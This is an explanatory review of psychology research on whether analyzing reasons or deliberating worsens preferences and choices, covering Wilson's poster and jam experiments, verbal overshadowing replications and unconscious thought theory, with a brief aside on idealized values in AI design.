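# Evidence That Analyzing Reasons and Deliberating Can Worsen Preferences and Choices

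## What it means for reflection to make a preference worse

In the 1980s psychologists began running experiments to test the common advice to think a hard choice over first. They ask some participants to explain their likes, compare options at length or dwell on a problem, give others an unrelated task, and then look at what each group prefers. In a fair number of these experiments, the participants who thought more did worse by some standard. Researchers still disagree about how many of the results hold up and whether the standard was sensible.

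The advice is old. In July 1772 the British scientist Joseph Priestley was deciding whether to become Lord Shelburne's librarian, which would bring a good salary and an influential patron but mean leaving a comfortable life in Leeds. Benjamin Franklin sent him a method, which The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* quotes at length. Franklin listed motives for and against in two columns over three or four days, then looked for where the balance lay. If another day or two brought nothing new, he decided. He granted that reasons lack "the precision of algebraic quantities", but he thought the method made him less likely to act rashly. Priestley took almost six months and accepted. Charles Darwin later drew up similar columns, headed "Marry" and "Not Marry", and married in January 1839. He and his wife had ten children and more than forty years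 together, so the decision looks like a good one, but nobody knows how he would have fared unmarried.

Janis and Mann (1977), in *Decision making*, turned Franklin's advice into a general claim two centuries later. They held that people should always decide analytically and vigilantly, and that those who do not are the most likely to "undergo unanticipated setbacks and experience postdecisional regret". Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, quoted that line to dispute it. In their experiment, students who explained their preferences before choosing a free poster were less happy with it weeks later than students who had not.

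The dispute is hard to settle partly because researchers can build careful procedure into their definition of a good decision. In *Encouraging Decision Vigilance Through Increased Accountability*, Fandt adopted Janis and Mann's idea that a decision's quality can be predicted from the procedure behind it, and measured how vigilantly 140 customer service representatives worked through a job-related exercise. That is a reasonable way to study vigilance, but a researcher who scores decisions by how carefully people made them can never discover that care did harm. Testing the advice to deliberate carefully requires a measure of decision quality that is independent of the procedure.

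### Preferences that people construct when asked

A preference is a person's ranking or liking of options, whether she states it or shows it in what she chooses or does. Deliberation is conscious, effortful thinking about what to choose or believe, and intuition is a judgment that comes quickly and without a stated chain of reasons. Reasons analysis is narrower than deliberation. A person is asked to explain why she likes or dislikes something, and then she rates it or chooses. Franklin's columns involve some reasons analysis, but also days of waiting and an attempt to weigh the two sides. Evidence that a few minutes of reasons analysis does harm is therefore only weak evidence against his method.

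A large body of research suggests that for many choices, people have no settled preference beforehand. They construct one when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind, so reflection may change the preference itself as well as lead people to misreport it. The way of asking also affects the answer, as the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed in a classic 1971 study using pairs of bets. One bet offered a good chance of a modest prize, and the other offered a slim chance of a large one. Many people chose the first but demanded a higher price for selling the second.

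The decoy effect is another case. Suppose a shopper is choosing between a cheap, plain camera and an expensive, good one. The shop adds a third camera that costs as much as the good one but takes worse pictures. Nobody should want the third camera, and it should not affect the choice between the other two. In practice, such an addition draws people toward the expensive, good camera. *Regret salience and accountability in the decoy effect* classes this as a plain decision error and reports that prompting people to think about regret reduces or removes it. So prompting people to think ahead can improve a constructed preference as well as worsen one.

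Researchers disagree about how far preferences are constructed. Wilson and colleagues assume that people left to themselves often form preferences that suit them, and that each person has a habitual way of evaluating things such as paintings, to which she returns once a passing influence has faded. If so, reflection can lead someone away from a decent preference she already had. If people have no such habitual way of evaluating, a claim that reflection made a preference worse needs a different standard.

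### Evaluation as a weighted sum

Much of this research relies, openly or not, on a simple model of how features add up to an overall evaluation:

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + ... + wₙxₙ

Here V is the person's overall evaluation of an option, each x is how well the option does on one attribute, and each w is an attribute weight, which is how much that attribute matters to her. This is Franklin's method with numbers added.

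Suppose Nadia is choosing between two flats and cares about two things, the feel of the place and the journey to work. She scores each from 0 to 10. Flat A gets 8 for feel and 4 for the journey. Flat B gets 5 and 9. Left to herself she gives feel a weight of 0.7 and the journey 0.3:

Flat A: 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 4 = 6.8

Flat B: 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 9 = 6.2

She prefers A. Now a friend asks her to write down why she likes each flat. The journey is easy to write about (it takes a certain number of minutes) and the feel of a room is not. While she writes, the weights drift to 0.4 and 0.6:

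Flat A: 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 4 = 5.6

Flat B: 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 9 = 7.4

She now prefers B by a wide margin, although she has learned nothing new about either flat. A smaller drift would also have reversed her ranking, since B comes out ahead whenever the weight on feel is below 0.625.

Wilson and colleagues propose this mechanism for reasons analysis. People focus on attributes that are easy to verbalize and sound like plausible causes of a liking, overlook others that had counted heavily, and adopt the attitude that their reasons imply. But the arithmetic would be the same if Nadia had been neglecting a journey she will make five hundred times a year and the writing exercise corrected that. The model can represent a change of weights, but it doesn't establish which weights were better.

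Few people multiply anything when they choose a flat, so the model doesn't describe how most people decide, but it describes their choices fairly well. In studies of hypothetical car purchases that The MIT Press Reader describes, researchers asked participants how much each attribute mattered to them, and most had picked the car with the highest total based on their own ratings.

### Five yardsticks

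Studies in this field call a preference worse on one of five grounds, and occasionally on two at once.

The topic became famous through a paper that judged preferences by their agreement with experts. *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991) compared students' preferences among strawberry jams with trained tasters' ratings, and their preferences among college courses with expert opinion. Students who analyzed their reasons agreed less with the experts. Two years later, Wilson and colleagues raised the objection that preferring a different jam from the experts may do no harm. Agreement with experts is a better standard when the experts know something that the chooser will later find out. The expert opinion on courses came from student evaluations, and a student who signs up for a badly taught course will learn what those evaluators knew, whereas someone eating jam may never come to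 share the tasters' preferences.

Post-choice satisfaction, or how content people are with a choice after living with it, avoids this problem by making the chooser the judge. But people tend to talk themselves into liking what they picked, so a bad choice can look acceptable a month later. This bias makes harm harder to detect, so a drop in satisfaction is more striking when it does appear. A harder problem is that discontent has more than one source. *Regret in Decision Making* proposes that regret has two components, one from comparing the outcome with what might have been and one from blaming oneself for choosing poorly. Two people with equally disappointing flats could feel different amounts of regret just because one can tell herself she was careful.

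Reflection can also make a preference worse by making it unstable. If a preference lasts only while the reasons behind it are fresh, a person who chooses during that time commits to something she will soon stop wanting. But people also change their minds because they learn, and some stable reactions are worth changing. Wilson and colleagues mention racial prejudice and the fear of public speaking as feelings that people might do well to reason themselves out of, even for a while.

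A related test is whether people's stated preferences predict what they later do. Hixon and Swann (1993) list several studies, published between 1984 and 1989, in which thinking weakened the link between attitudes and behaviour. However, an attitude that fails to predict behaviour is not always a worse one. A smoker who thinks hard, concludes that she wants to stop and smokes an hour later has predicted her behaviour badly but may still have the better preference.

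The clearest evidence that reflection has made a judgment worse is an error against a known right answer, a standard that suits logic puzzles and forecasts. Preferences rarely have a right answer, so experimenters sometimes define one. In many of the car studies, they fixed the importance of every attribute in advance, a method The MIT Press Reader criticizes because it could make cupholders count as much as fuel economy. Participants who don't care about cupholders could then make a sensible choice and have it scored as wrong. The decoy effect is an intermediate case, because it reveals an error without identifying the right answer. A shopper who switches cameras because of an irrelevant third option has made a mistake, but the inconsistency alone doesn't show whether it was in the original preference or the new one.

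Different measures of a good choice can disagree about the same choice. Suppose Nadia writes down her reasons for choosing between two flats and takes flat B because of them. Three letting agents who see both flats rate B higher, and the journey is as short as she expected, so she does well on expert agreement and factual accuracy. But a month after moving in she wishes she had taken A, and by the end of the year she is less content than her friends who chose flats without writing anything down. She had expected to stay three years and is already reading advertisements for other flats. These failures could have other explanations, since she might have tired of any flat after a month, a noisy neighbour might have moved in upstairs, or she might have a new job across town. Still, they all suggest that she chose badly, and they come from her own later judgment and behaviour, which matter more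 than the agents' ratings because she is the one who lives there. If there is no noisy neighbour or new job, the case that she chose badly is fairly good. The case that writing down her reasons caused the bad choice is weaker, because nobody can observe how her year would have gone if she hadn't.

### Why the question reaches beyond shopping

Wilson and colleagues point out that many forms of psychotherapy treat introspection as an integral part of healing. Some philosophers go further and use reflection to define which desires are rational or what is good for a person. Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), counted a desire as rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. Peter Railton argued in the 1980s that a person's good is what a fully informed and fully rational version of herself would want her actual self to want. The philosopher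 Dorsey summarizes the general view as holding that my good depends on what I would desire with full information or full experience, and that my present desires do not settle it. This view is appealing because present desires can rest on false beliefs. Someone who reaches for a glass of petrol, believing it is gin, does not want the petrol in any sense worth satisfying.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, applied the idea to AI design in 2004 under the name "coherent extrapolated volition". He proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, to the extent that those wants agree. Such a system would have to work out where reflection leads, so if some ways of reflecting lead people astray, it matters a great deal which one the system extrapolates.

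The jam tasting does not refute Brandt's and Railton's accounts, because they had in mind a thinker with all the facts, and a student filling out a questionnaire doesn't have them all. Full information would correct every x for Nadia, such as how the rooms feel in November and how often the train is late. It is much less clear that it would correct the weights, which reasons analysis seems to disturb.

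Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, raises a general version of this worry. On these theories, the result of the right reflective procedure is correct because that procedure produced it, and there is no independent truth about a person's values to check it against. The theories therefore depend on identifying the right procedure. If a novel free of falsehoods and logical errors reliably turned altruists into egoists, it would be unclear whether ideal reflection includes reading it. An altruist would call the book brainwashing before reading it and a revelation afterwards. She could let her present attitudes decide, but those may conflict with one another or be mistaken, and reflection was supposed to correct mistakes. She could let her idealized attitudes decide, but she would first need to know which idealization to use, which is the question she started with. Carlsmith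 concludes that people cannot forever aim at the self they would become under ideal conditions and must partly create themselves, often here and now.

Carlsmith takes seriously the reply that most sensible procedures for reflection might reach roughly the same conclusions, or close enough for a person to defer to those procedures. Whether they do is partly an empirical question about how human preferences respond to different kinds of thinking, and experiments can at least begin to answer it.

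### What the experiments can measure

People who deliberate for a long time may be more anxious than people who don't, or may face harder choices, so comparing the two groups would prove little about the effect of deliberation. Experiments address this problem by randomly assigning people to reflect or do something else. The groups are then alike on average, so researchers can attribute a later difference between them to reflection, allowing for chance.

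The usual measure of such a gap is the effect size d, which is the difference between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores). If one group rates its satisfaction at 7.0 and the other at 6.5, with a standard deviation of 1.0, then d is 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Even with a medium effect, the groups overlap considerably. If scores are bell-shaped, about 31 percent of the more satisfied group still falls below the other group's average.

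Luck matters most in small studies. With twenty people in each group, a difference passes the usual significance test (chance alone would produce one that big less than one time in twenty) only if d is about 0.64 or more. If the true effect is 0.3, every such study that detects it will show an effect at least twice the real size, and journals have tended to publish the studies that detect something. Preregistration and replication help. In a preregistered study, researchers publicly commit to a plan and analysis beforehand, so they cannot try several analyses and keep the most flattering. A replication repeats an earlier study with new participants, preferably many more of them.

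## The poster and jam experiments on explaining one's likes

The poster experiment had 43 participants, so chance could have affected its results a good deal. But it tests more directly than the more famous jam tasting whether explaining a preference leads people to make choices they later like less.

### Five posters and a phone call

Wilson and colleagues recruited women students at the University of Virginia for a study called "Posters", in which they took part one at a time for course credit or five dollars. Each student sat about three metres from five posters. Two showed paintings, Monet's water lilies and Van Gogh's irises, and had scored well in a pretest. The other three were humorous and had scored badly: a cartoon of animals in a hot air balloon and two photographs of cats, one captioned "Gimme a Break".

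Twenty-two students were randomly assigned to write down why they liked or disliked each poster, supposedly to organize their thoughts. The other 21 wrote about why they had chosen their major and their university, and about their career plans. Both groups therefore spent the time writing out reasons and differed only in the subject they wrote about.

The researchers tried to keep students from tailoring their responses to the experimenter. She told those who wrote about the posters that they would not have to hand in their answers, and she later dropped the sheets in a trash can. She left the room while students rated each poster from 1 to 9, and they put the ratings through a slot in a covered box. Then she announced that the study was over and that, as a surprise, each student could take a poster home. She left again while they chose. The posters were rolled up in bins with only their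 blank backs showing, so she could not tell which one a student had taken. The researchers worked that out later by counting the remaining posters.

Control students rated the paintings at about 7 on average and the humorous posters at just under 4. Students who had explained their likes rated the paintings at about 6 and the humorous posters at about 5.5. Most students in both groups chose a painting to take home, but eight of the 22 who gave reasons chose a humorous poster, compared with one of the 21 control students.

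At the end of the semester, another experimenter, who did not know which group anyone had been in, telephoned the students and reached 40 of them. The calls came an average of 25 days after the session. The first eight participants waited much longer, but the result holds without them. The caller asked whether they still had the poster and, to check, had them read out the manufacturer's name from the bottom edge. The caller also asked whether they had hung it up, whether they would keep it when they left for the summer, how much they liked it now, and how much money they would sell it for.

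Wilson and colleagues converted the answers to standard scores, which measure how many standard deviations an answer lies from the overall average. Control students averaged +0.26 and students who had given reasons averaged −0.26. The reported test implies an effect size d of about 0.73, a little above the 0.64 needed for significance with twenty people per group. The 95 percent confidence interval, the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from roughly 0.1, which is almost no effect, to 1.4, which is a very large one.

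The drop in satisfaction seems to have come after the choice. Students who wrote rated the poster they were about to take slightly higher than control students rated theirs, about 8.4 against 7.9, which suggests that writing hadn't made them like posters less in general. Writing also didn't make students rate the posters more similarly, since the gap between a student's highest and lowest ratings was about the same in both groups.

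### Strawberry jams and college courses

Wilson and Schooler had already published two studies that used expert opinion as the standard. In the jam study, 49 students tasted five strawberry jams that varied in quality according to trained tasters. Half then wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, and the rest wrote down why they had chosen their major. Everyone then rated the jams. According to the MIT Press Reader, the rankings of students who had written about their major had a correlation of 0.55 with the experts' rankings (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship), compared with 0.11 for students who had explained their likes and dislikes.

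The course study was much larger, with 243 students, and the choice had consequences. Students read detailed information about nine psychology courses they could take. One group wrote down why they would or would not want to take each course. Another group rated, as they read, whether each piece of information made them more or less likely to enrol. A control group only read the information. The "experts" were students who had already taken the courses. Wilson and Schooler later checked which courses the participants registered for.

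Students who had rated every piece of information preferred the well-regarded courses less than control students did. Students who had written reasons did not differ significantly from the control group in their ratings. At registration, both groups were less likely than control students to sign up for the well-regarded courses, although neither was more likely to sign up for the poor ones. Rating everything had a larger harmful effect than giving reasons. The course study had five times as many participants as the jam study and found a weaker effect of analyzing reasons, which affects how much weight to give the jam result.

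Wilson and Schooler have a different explanation for the harm from rating every item. They think evaluating many attributes makes people's judgments more moderate, so people distinguish less between the options. A student who pauses over each fact may end up treating the time of a lecture as almost as important as whether the lecturer can teach. Rating every item is closer to Franklin's two columns than analyzing reasons is, since he also tried to write down every consideration. But Franklin then weighed the two columns against each other, whereas the students rated each fact separately.

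### How attribute weights could shift and then return

Wilson and colleagues propose that analyzing reasons leads people to give some attributes too much weight and others too little. Their example is a person who likes a Monet painting of a haystack. When asked why, she most easily thinks of the unpleasantness of some of the colours and how boring a haystack is as a subject. These mild criticisms are sensible but had little to do with her first reaction. She nevertheless concludes from them that she doesn't like the painting so much.

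The students' written reasons give this account some support. They wrote an average of 2.85 reasons per poster, about three quarters of which concerned the colours or other content of the picture. On average, they gave 1.95 reasons for liking each humorous poster and 0.92 for disliking it, compared with 1.59 and 1.20 for each painting. The control group preferred the paintings, so the reasons given for the paintings should have been more favourable than those for the humorous posters. Students seem to have found it easier to think of something good to write about the humorous posters.

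An assistant then scored how favourable each student's written reasons were. For each student, these scores were correlated with the ratings she gave afterwards (0.93 on average) and with the poster she took (0.58 on average). Even a correlation as high as 0.93 doesn't show by itself that writing the reasons changed the ratings, because a student who simply wrote down what she already felt would produce the same correlation. The difference between the randomly assigned groups does show that writing changed the ratings. Wilson and colleagues did not measure what students thought of the posters before they wrote, so nobody can tell how any one student's opinion changed.

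The weighted-sum model can represent the whole sequence. Suppose Ines is choosing between a Monet and a cat poster, and two attributes matter to her. One is the effect of the picture as a whole, which she would struggle to describe. The other is how much there is to point to, such as a joke or a caption. The Monet scores 9 and 2 on these, and the cat scores 4 and 8. Ines normally gives the overall effect a weight of 0.8 and the describable features 0.2:

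Monet: 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 2 = 7.6

Cat: 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 8 = 4.8

Writing about the posters pushes the weight on overall effect down to 0.4. Ines takes the cat home, and half of the remaining shift then fades each week, so that after t weeks the weight is

w = 0.8 − 0.4 × (½)ᵗ

| Time | Weight on overall effect | Monet | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before writing | 0.80 | 7.6 | 4.8 |
| Just after writing | 0.40 | 4.8 | 6.4 |
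| One week later | 0.60 | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| Two weeks later | 0.70 | 6.9 | 5.2 |
| Three weeks later | 0.75 | 7.3 | 5.0 |

The ranking flips when she writes and flips back about five days later, when the weight passes 0.545. By the time the phone rings, she values the cat at about 5, down from 6.4 on the day she chose it, and would rather have the Monet. The rate of fading is invented, but a slower one would only delay the regret. The same scores also illustrate the flattening in the course study. With equal weights, the posters are rated 5.5 and 6.0, close enough that a passing mood could change which one she prefers.

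If this account is right, students who explained their likes and took a painting anyway should have had nothing to regret, and should even have come to like it more as the old weights returned. But the fourteen students who did this were also less satisfied than the control students who took paintings, though they were happier than the students who had explained their likes and taken a humorous poster. Wilson and colleagues point out that students sorted themselves into these subgroups, some of which are extremely small, so the comparison is weak evidence for or against the account. This leaves the overall drop in satisfaction as the best-supported finding. The explanation for it is much less secure, and Wilson and colleagues say it needs more direct testing.

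Another, simpler explanation for part of the drop is that jokes wear off. A cat saying "Gimme a Break" might be funny for a week and tiresome after three, whatever weights its owner used in choosing it. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because only one control student took a humorous poster. On either explanation the students who gave reasons chose worse, but if the jokes wore off, their mistake was failing to predict that they would tire of the poster.

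### Objections, replies and missing replications

Expert taste is a questionable standard for ordinary jam eaters, and Wilson and colleagues ran the poster experiment to address that objection. Other doubts concern the procedure. According to the MIT Press Reader, most of the jam participants tasted all five jams before they explained any of them. By the time they wrote about the second jam, they had tasted three others since, and they may have relied on whatever was easy to remember, such as lumps. A footnote in the original paper reports that five participants explained each jam straight after tasting it and that their ratings agreed more closely with the experts', but a group that small is weak evidence at most.

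The poster experiment also partly answers this doubt. The students wrote with the posters hanging in front of them, so they didn't have to reconstruct anything from memory, yet their ratings still changed. Fading memory may have made the jam result larger, but it can't be the only way that explaining changes a preference.

A harder objection is that participants may have wanted to look consistent. In the jam study too, the liking that students expressed in their reasons closely matched their ratings, and The MIT Press Reader suggests that they may have made the two agree because they expected someone to check. The trash can, the covered box and the unobserved choice in the poster experiment were sensible precautions against this, but they can't rule out a wish to be consistent in one's own eyes. A student who has just written half a page in favour of a balloon cartoon might feel silly taking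 a Monet even if nobody sees her. In that case, her preference would not have changed, and explaining it would only have stopped her from acting on it. The difference matters little for advice about choosing, because she ends up with the wrong poster either way.

The theory also assumes that people have poor access to how they weigh things up. *Introspective access to value based multi attribute choice processes* notes that different areas of psychology disagree sharply about this. One influential view, which goes back to Nisbett and Wilson in the 1970s, is that people don't know what drives most of their choices and work out an explanation afterwards (post hoc rationalization). The car studies, in which most people picked the car that their own importance ratings favoured, suggest that access is sometimes quite good. But mileage is easy to put a number on, and people have much less practice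 at describing jam.

The remaining worry is sample size. Wilson and colleagues used only women, partly because more were available, and their earlier studies had shown no sex differences. But each group had only twenty people, and only replication can make up for that. There appears to be no published direct replication of either the poster experiment or the jam study. JoVE, a publisher of filmed experiments, has a teaching version of the jam procedure, but that is no substitute for a preregistered study with several hundred participants. This gap is surprising for results that are more than thirty years old and so often repeated in popular books. The case for them rests on related experiments, which used different materials and in some instances came from different researchers.

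### When explaining does harm and when it helps

Knowledge of art seems to protect people from the effect of giving reasons. Wilson and colleagues counted how many art courses each student had taken and split the group at the median, although they lacked this information for the first eight participants. Among students who knew little about art, those in the control group rated the paintings at 7.39 and the humorous posters at 3.63. Those who gave reasons rated the paintings at 5.56 and the posters at 6.08, so on average they preferred the posters. Among the more knowledgeable students, both groups preferred the paintings by a clear margin.

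Satisfaction followed the same pattern. Among students who knew little about art, it was +0.21 in the control group and −0.54 in the group that gave reasons, compared with +0.14 and −0.02 among knowledgeable students. However, the direct test of whether the effect differed by level of knowledge was not significant (p = 0.14). Wilson and colleagues did get a significant result when they tested whether students who knew little and gave reasons differed from everyone else, but that is an easier test to pass. The pattern is more believable because a 1989 experiment by Wilson, Kraft and Dunn found that explaining political attitudes changed them among people who knew little about politics but not among knowledgeable people.

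The proposed explanation is that knowledgeable people's beliefs mostly agree with one another, so whichever few come to mind support the attitude they already had. Someone with only vague, mixed impressions may happen to think of ones that conflict with their attitude. On this account, even an incorrect reason can be harmless if it supports the existing attitude. If a woman likes a painting and explains that it has nice colours, she will still like it even if the colours had nothing to do with why she did.

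Explaining a preference is also less likely to change it when the reasons are easy to put into words. Wilson and colleagues give the example of a can opener, which people can like for only a few plausible reasons. Those are probably the real reasons, so a person who explains her choice is unlikely to talk herself into a different one. Reasons for liking a painting, a jam or a romantic partner are harder to put into words. The experiments they cite also suggest that paying attention to one's feelings about something, without trying to explain them, does not disrupt attitudes in the same way and may strengthen the feelings. Asking a person how a flat makes her feel may therefore be safer than asking why she likes it.

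Critics might object that a few minutes of writing isn't much like serious thought, and Wilson and colleagues concede that a longer and deeper analysis might turn out differently. Wilson and Kraft found that when people analyzed the reasons for their feelings about a dating relationship four times, on separate occasions, their attitudes changed about as much as when they did it once. But repeating a shallow exercise doesn't show what a deeper analysis would do.

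McMackin and Slovic (2000), in *When Does Explicit Justification Impair Decision Making?*, showed that asking people to give reasons can improve or worsen their judgments, depending on the task. Participants judged how much others would like various advertisements, which depends mostly on a quick overall impression. They also estimated uncertain quantities, such as the length of the Amazon, where it helps to work from facts one already knows. Those who gave reasons did worse on the advertisements and better on the quantities. This result is hard to reconcile with any general claim that thinking is bad for judgment, but it fits the idea that writing reasons pushes people towards piecemeal thinking, which helps with some problems and hurts with others.

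Forecasts of sporting events are useful here because they can be checked within days. Halberstadt and Levine (1999) asked people who considered themselves basketball experts to predict the results of the eight games in one round of the American college championship, in 1995 and again in 1996. Those who first analyzed their reasons picked fewer winners than those who didn't. This may still fit with the finding that knowledge protects people from this effect, because a keen fan knows plenty of facts on both sides of a game (an injured guard, a hot streak, a hostile crowd), so her beliefs may be less consistent than those of a student who has taken several art courses and likes Monet. Good forecasters also rely heavily on a team's past record, and a fan looking for interesting reasons can easily give it too little weight.

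Singleton, Reade and Brown's *Going with your Gut* reports something similar outside the laboratory. Among 150 people who forecast all 380 matches of an English Premier League season, revising a forecast before kick-off tended to make it worse. But the forecasters chose when to revise and weren't asked for reasons, so this is weaker evidence about the effect of explaining than the basketball experiment.

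An experiment by the social psychologist Nalini Ambady suggests that giving reasons worsens judgments for some reason other than the time it takes. Her participants judged college teachers from brief clips, either immediately, after a delay, after a distracting task, or after reporting their reasons. Those who gave reasons were much less accurate than the other three groups, which were about equally accurate. Tordesillas and Chaiken (1999) raised a different possibility in the title of a paper on introspection and decision-making, *Thinking Too Much or Too Little?* A person who is busy explaining her preference may pay less attention to the information in front of her. If so, the problem in the course study would be that participants thought too little about the courses.

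None of these researchers recommends trusting every first reaction. In *Reflections on Conscious Reflection*, Halberstadt and Wilson (2008) accept that people can make good decisions from quick, unanalyzed responses, but they also list automatic prejudice and misused rules of thumb among the ways intuition goes wrong.

### Describing a face and then failing to recognize it

The broader idea that putting something into words can interfere with nonverbal knowledge has been tested much more severely than the poster and jam results. In 1990, Jonathan Schooler, who worked on both of those studies, and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed participants a video of a bank robbery. Some then described the robber in writing, while others did an unrelated task. Those who had described him were 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out of a set of photographs. The researchers called this effect verbal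 overshadowing.

Putting an experience into words should do the most harm when a person perceives more than she can say. *The Misremembrance of Wines Past* (Melcher and Schooler, 1996) examined this with people who didn't drink wine, untrained wine drinkers, and trained tasters. Only the untrained drinkers got worse at recognizing a wine after describing it. They had learned to taste differences but not to name them, roughly like a student who likes Monet but has never taken an art course.

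Later studies of faces tended to find smaller effects, and critics suspected that journals had favoured positive results. In response, 31 laboratories ran the same preregistered experiment with the original video and photographs, as Alogna, Attaya and Aucoin (2014) report in *Contribution to Alonga et al (2014). Registered replication report*. Participants watched the 44-second film, spent five minutes either describing the robber or listing countries and their capitals, did a crossword for twenty minutes and then looked at eight faces. Describing the robber lowered correct identifications by 4 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 0.9 to 7.2), compared with 22 points in the most similar original experiment.

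But the organizers had mistakenly reversed the order of the filler task and the description. In the original experiment, the twenty-minute filler task came before the description, and the photographs came straight after the description. Schooler had checked the protocol and missed the error too. A participating laboratory spotted it before anyone had analyzed the data, and 22 of the laboratories then ran the experiment again in the correct order. This time the loss was 16 percentage points (interval 12 to 20), and all 22 found a difference in the same direction.

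This is strong evidence that describing a face can impair recognizing it, and that the size of the effect depends heavily on timing. It is less clear which interval matters, because reversing the order changed both the time between seeing the robber and describing him and the time between describing him and seeing the photographs. If the harm occurs only when a line-up immediately follows the description, police have little reason to worry, because witnesses rarely face one so soon. But if a delay before the description is enough to cause it, most witnesses are at risk.

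When participants in the replications failed to pick the robber, those who had described him were more likely than control participants to say that he was not there, and less likely to pick an innocent face. Alogna and colleagues suggest that describing the robber may distort the memory of him, or may simply make people more reluctant to choose anyone. They could not tell which, because every set of photographs included the robber. Such reluctance reduces correct identifications when the culprit is present, but it would protect an innocent suspect when the culprit is absent.

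Schooler (2014), in *Turning the Lens*, took the results as proof that the effect is genuine, but granted that it was smaller than he had first reported. He thinks small studies and chance could explain the decline, though he reluctantly suspects that something stranger is going on. The ordinary explanation seems sufficient, because the original experiment that found a loss of 22 points was so small that its confidence interval ran from less than 1 to 44.

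The poster experiment was of a similar size, and its effect could well shrink in the same way in a large replication. The timing result suggests that a replication should also vary the delay between writing and choosing. Wilson and colleagues had their students choose within minutes of writing, when the words were freshest. A student who chose her poster a week after writing down her reasons might well have taken the Monet.

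## The claim that distraction beats deliberation in complex choices

Wilson and Schooler had concluded only that explaining a preference can sometimes make it worse. In 2006 four psychologists at the University of Amsterdam went much further, arguing that people facing a complicated choice do better if they stop thinking about it and leave it to the unconscious. Journalists liked the idea, and BBC News soon passed on the advice to sleep on it. Most of the later evidence contradicts the psychologists' claim.

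### Twelve facts about each of four cars

In *On Making the Right Choice*, Dijksterhuis, Bos and colleagues (2006) had participants read about four hypothetical cars. Each car had four attributes in the simple version and 12 in the complex version. Participants in the complex version therefore saw 48 statements, one after another, such as that a car had good mileage. The best car was good on 75 percent of its attributes, two cars on half, and the worst on 25 percent. Some participants then thought about the cars for four minutes. Others solved anagrams for four minutes, knowing they would have to choose a car afterwards.

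In the simple version, participants who thought about the cars generally picked the best one. In the complex version, only 25 percent of them did, according to The MIT Press Reader, compared with 60 percent of those distracted with anagrams. Guessing at random among the four cars would also give 25 percent. The distracted participants did about equally well in both versions. But each group had only about 20 people, so the famous result is that about 12 distracted participants chose the best car, compared with about five who deliberated.

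The experiment had no group that chose immediately, so it can't show whether distraction improved choices or deliberation worsened them. Two years earlier, Dijksterhuis's *Think Different* (2004) had reported three experiments with such a group. Students judged flats or possible roommates, and Dijksterhuis measured the quality of their judgments either by how many chose the best option or by how much higher they rated the best option than the worst.

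| Experiment | Immediate choice | Thinking | Distraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flats (63 students), rating gap | 0.47 | 0.44 | 1.23 |
| Flats (94 students), chose the best | 36% | 47% | 59% |
| Roommates (145 students), rating gap | 2.08 | 2.72 | 3.15 |

The distracted group did best in every experiment, but its lead over the thinking group was statistically significant only in the roommate experiment. In the second experiment, 16 of the 27 distracted students chose the best flat, compared with 16 of the 34 who had thought about it, and Dijksterhuis reported no test of that difference. He reported that distraction beat immediate choice, but he used a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. Nieuwenstein and van Rijn (2012), in *The unconscious thought advantage*, call this result an error, and it is not significant on the usual two-tailed test.

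### The claims of unconscious thought theory

Dijksterhuis and Nordgren (2006) developed these ideas into unconscious thought theory, which makes several claims that researchers can test separately.

People can hold only about seven items in mind at once, so someone thinking over 48 facts will consider just a few of them. The main claim is that unconscious thought has no such limit and can combine them all. If so, people who deliberate should choose worse as the options become more complex, while distracted people should do about equally well however complex the options are. To support the claim, Dijksterhuis cites estimates that consciousness processes 40 to 60 bits of information per second and the whole human system about 11 million. But about 10 million of those bits are visual, and seeing a kitchen in detail is very different from weighing it against a long commute. Dijksterhuis himself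 grants that a system with high capacity may do only simple work, as when a powerful computer does nothing except sort mail.

According to the theory, unconscious thought also weights attributes better. On this view, conscious thinkers give too much weight to whatever is easy to put into words, as Wilson and colleagues proposed, and distracted people do not. Distracted people's preferences should therefore fit their own priorities more closely. The roommate experiment can test this because students also rated how important each attribute was to them. The correlation between these ratings and their preferences was 0.48 after distraction, 0.39 after an immediate judgment and 0.21 after thinking. This is the predicted order, but the differences were not significant, and students rated importance only after judging the roommates.

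In the theory, conscious thought's one advantage is precision. It can follow a strict rule, such as never exceeding a certain rent, so it should do better when only one or two attributes matter.

Finally, if people think about the choice unconsciously while solving anagrams, as the theory holds, they should choose better than people who choose immediately, and their memories should become better organized. In another of the 2004 experiments, students read 18 sentences about a man called Jeroen that showed him to be intelligent, extroverted or left-wing. Dijksterhuis distracted some of the students before asking them to recall the sentences, and those students were more likely to group the sentences by trait. This is some evidence that memories change during distraction, but better-organized memories don't guarantee a better choice. A break could also help by letting people forget a bad first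 approach, without any unconscious thinking.

### Failed replications and a search for the right conditions

Other researchers soon had trouble reproducing the effect. In *New findings on unconscious versus conscious thought in decision making* (2008), Acker did not replicate it with 98 Australian students, then pooled 17 experiments and found little evidence that distraction helps. Only five of the 17 had shown a significant advantage for distraction, and those five had the largest effects and the smallest samples.

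In 2012 Nieuwenstein and van Rijn listed 55 published experiments. Distraction led to significantly better choices in 25 and deliberation in four, while 26 found no significant difference. If distraction had no effect and researchers published every result, chance would produce only one or two significant results in its favour. So either the effect is real under some conditions, or researchers and journals had selected the results that favoured it.

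Strick, Dijksterhuis and colleagues defended the first explanation in a 2011 meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others). They included unpublished data, which should reduce bias from selective publication, and found an average advantage for distraction of 0.22 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.13 to 0.31. The advantage was larger when experimenters described one option completely before starting on the next, showed pictures, presented the facts quickly, or distracted people with a word-search puzzle instead of anagrams.

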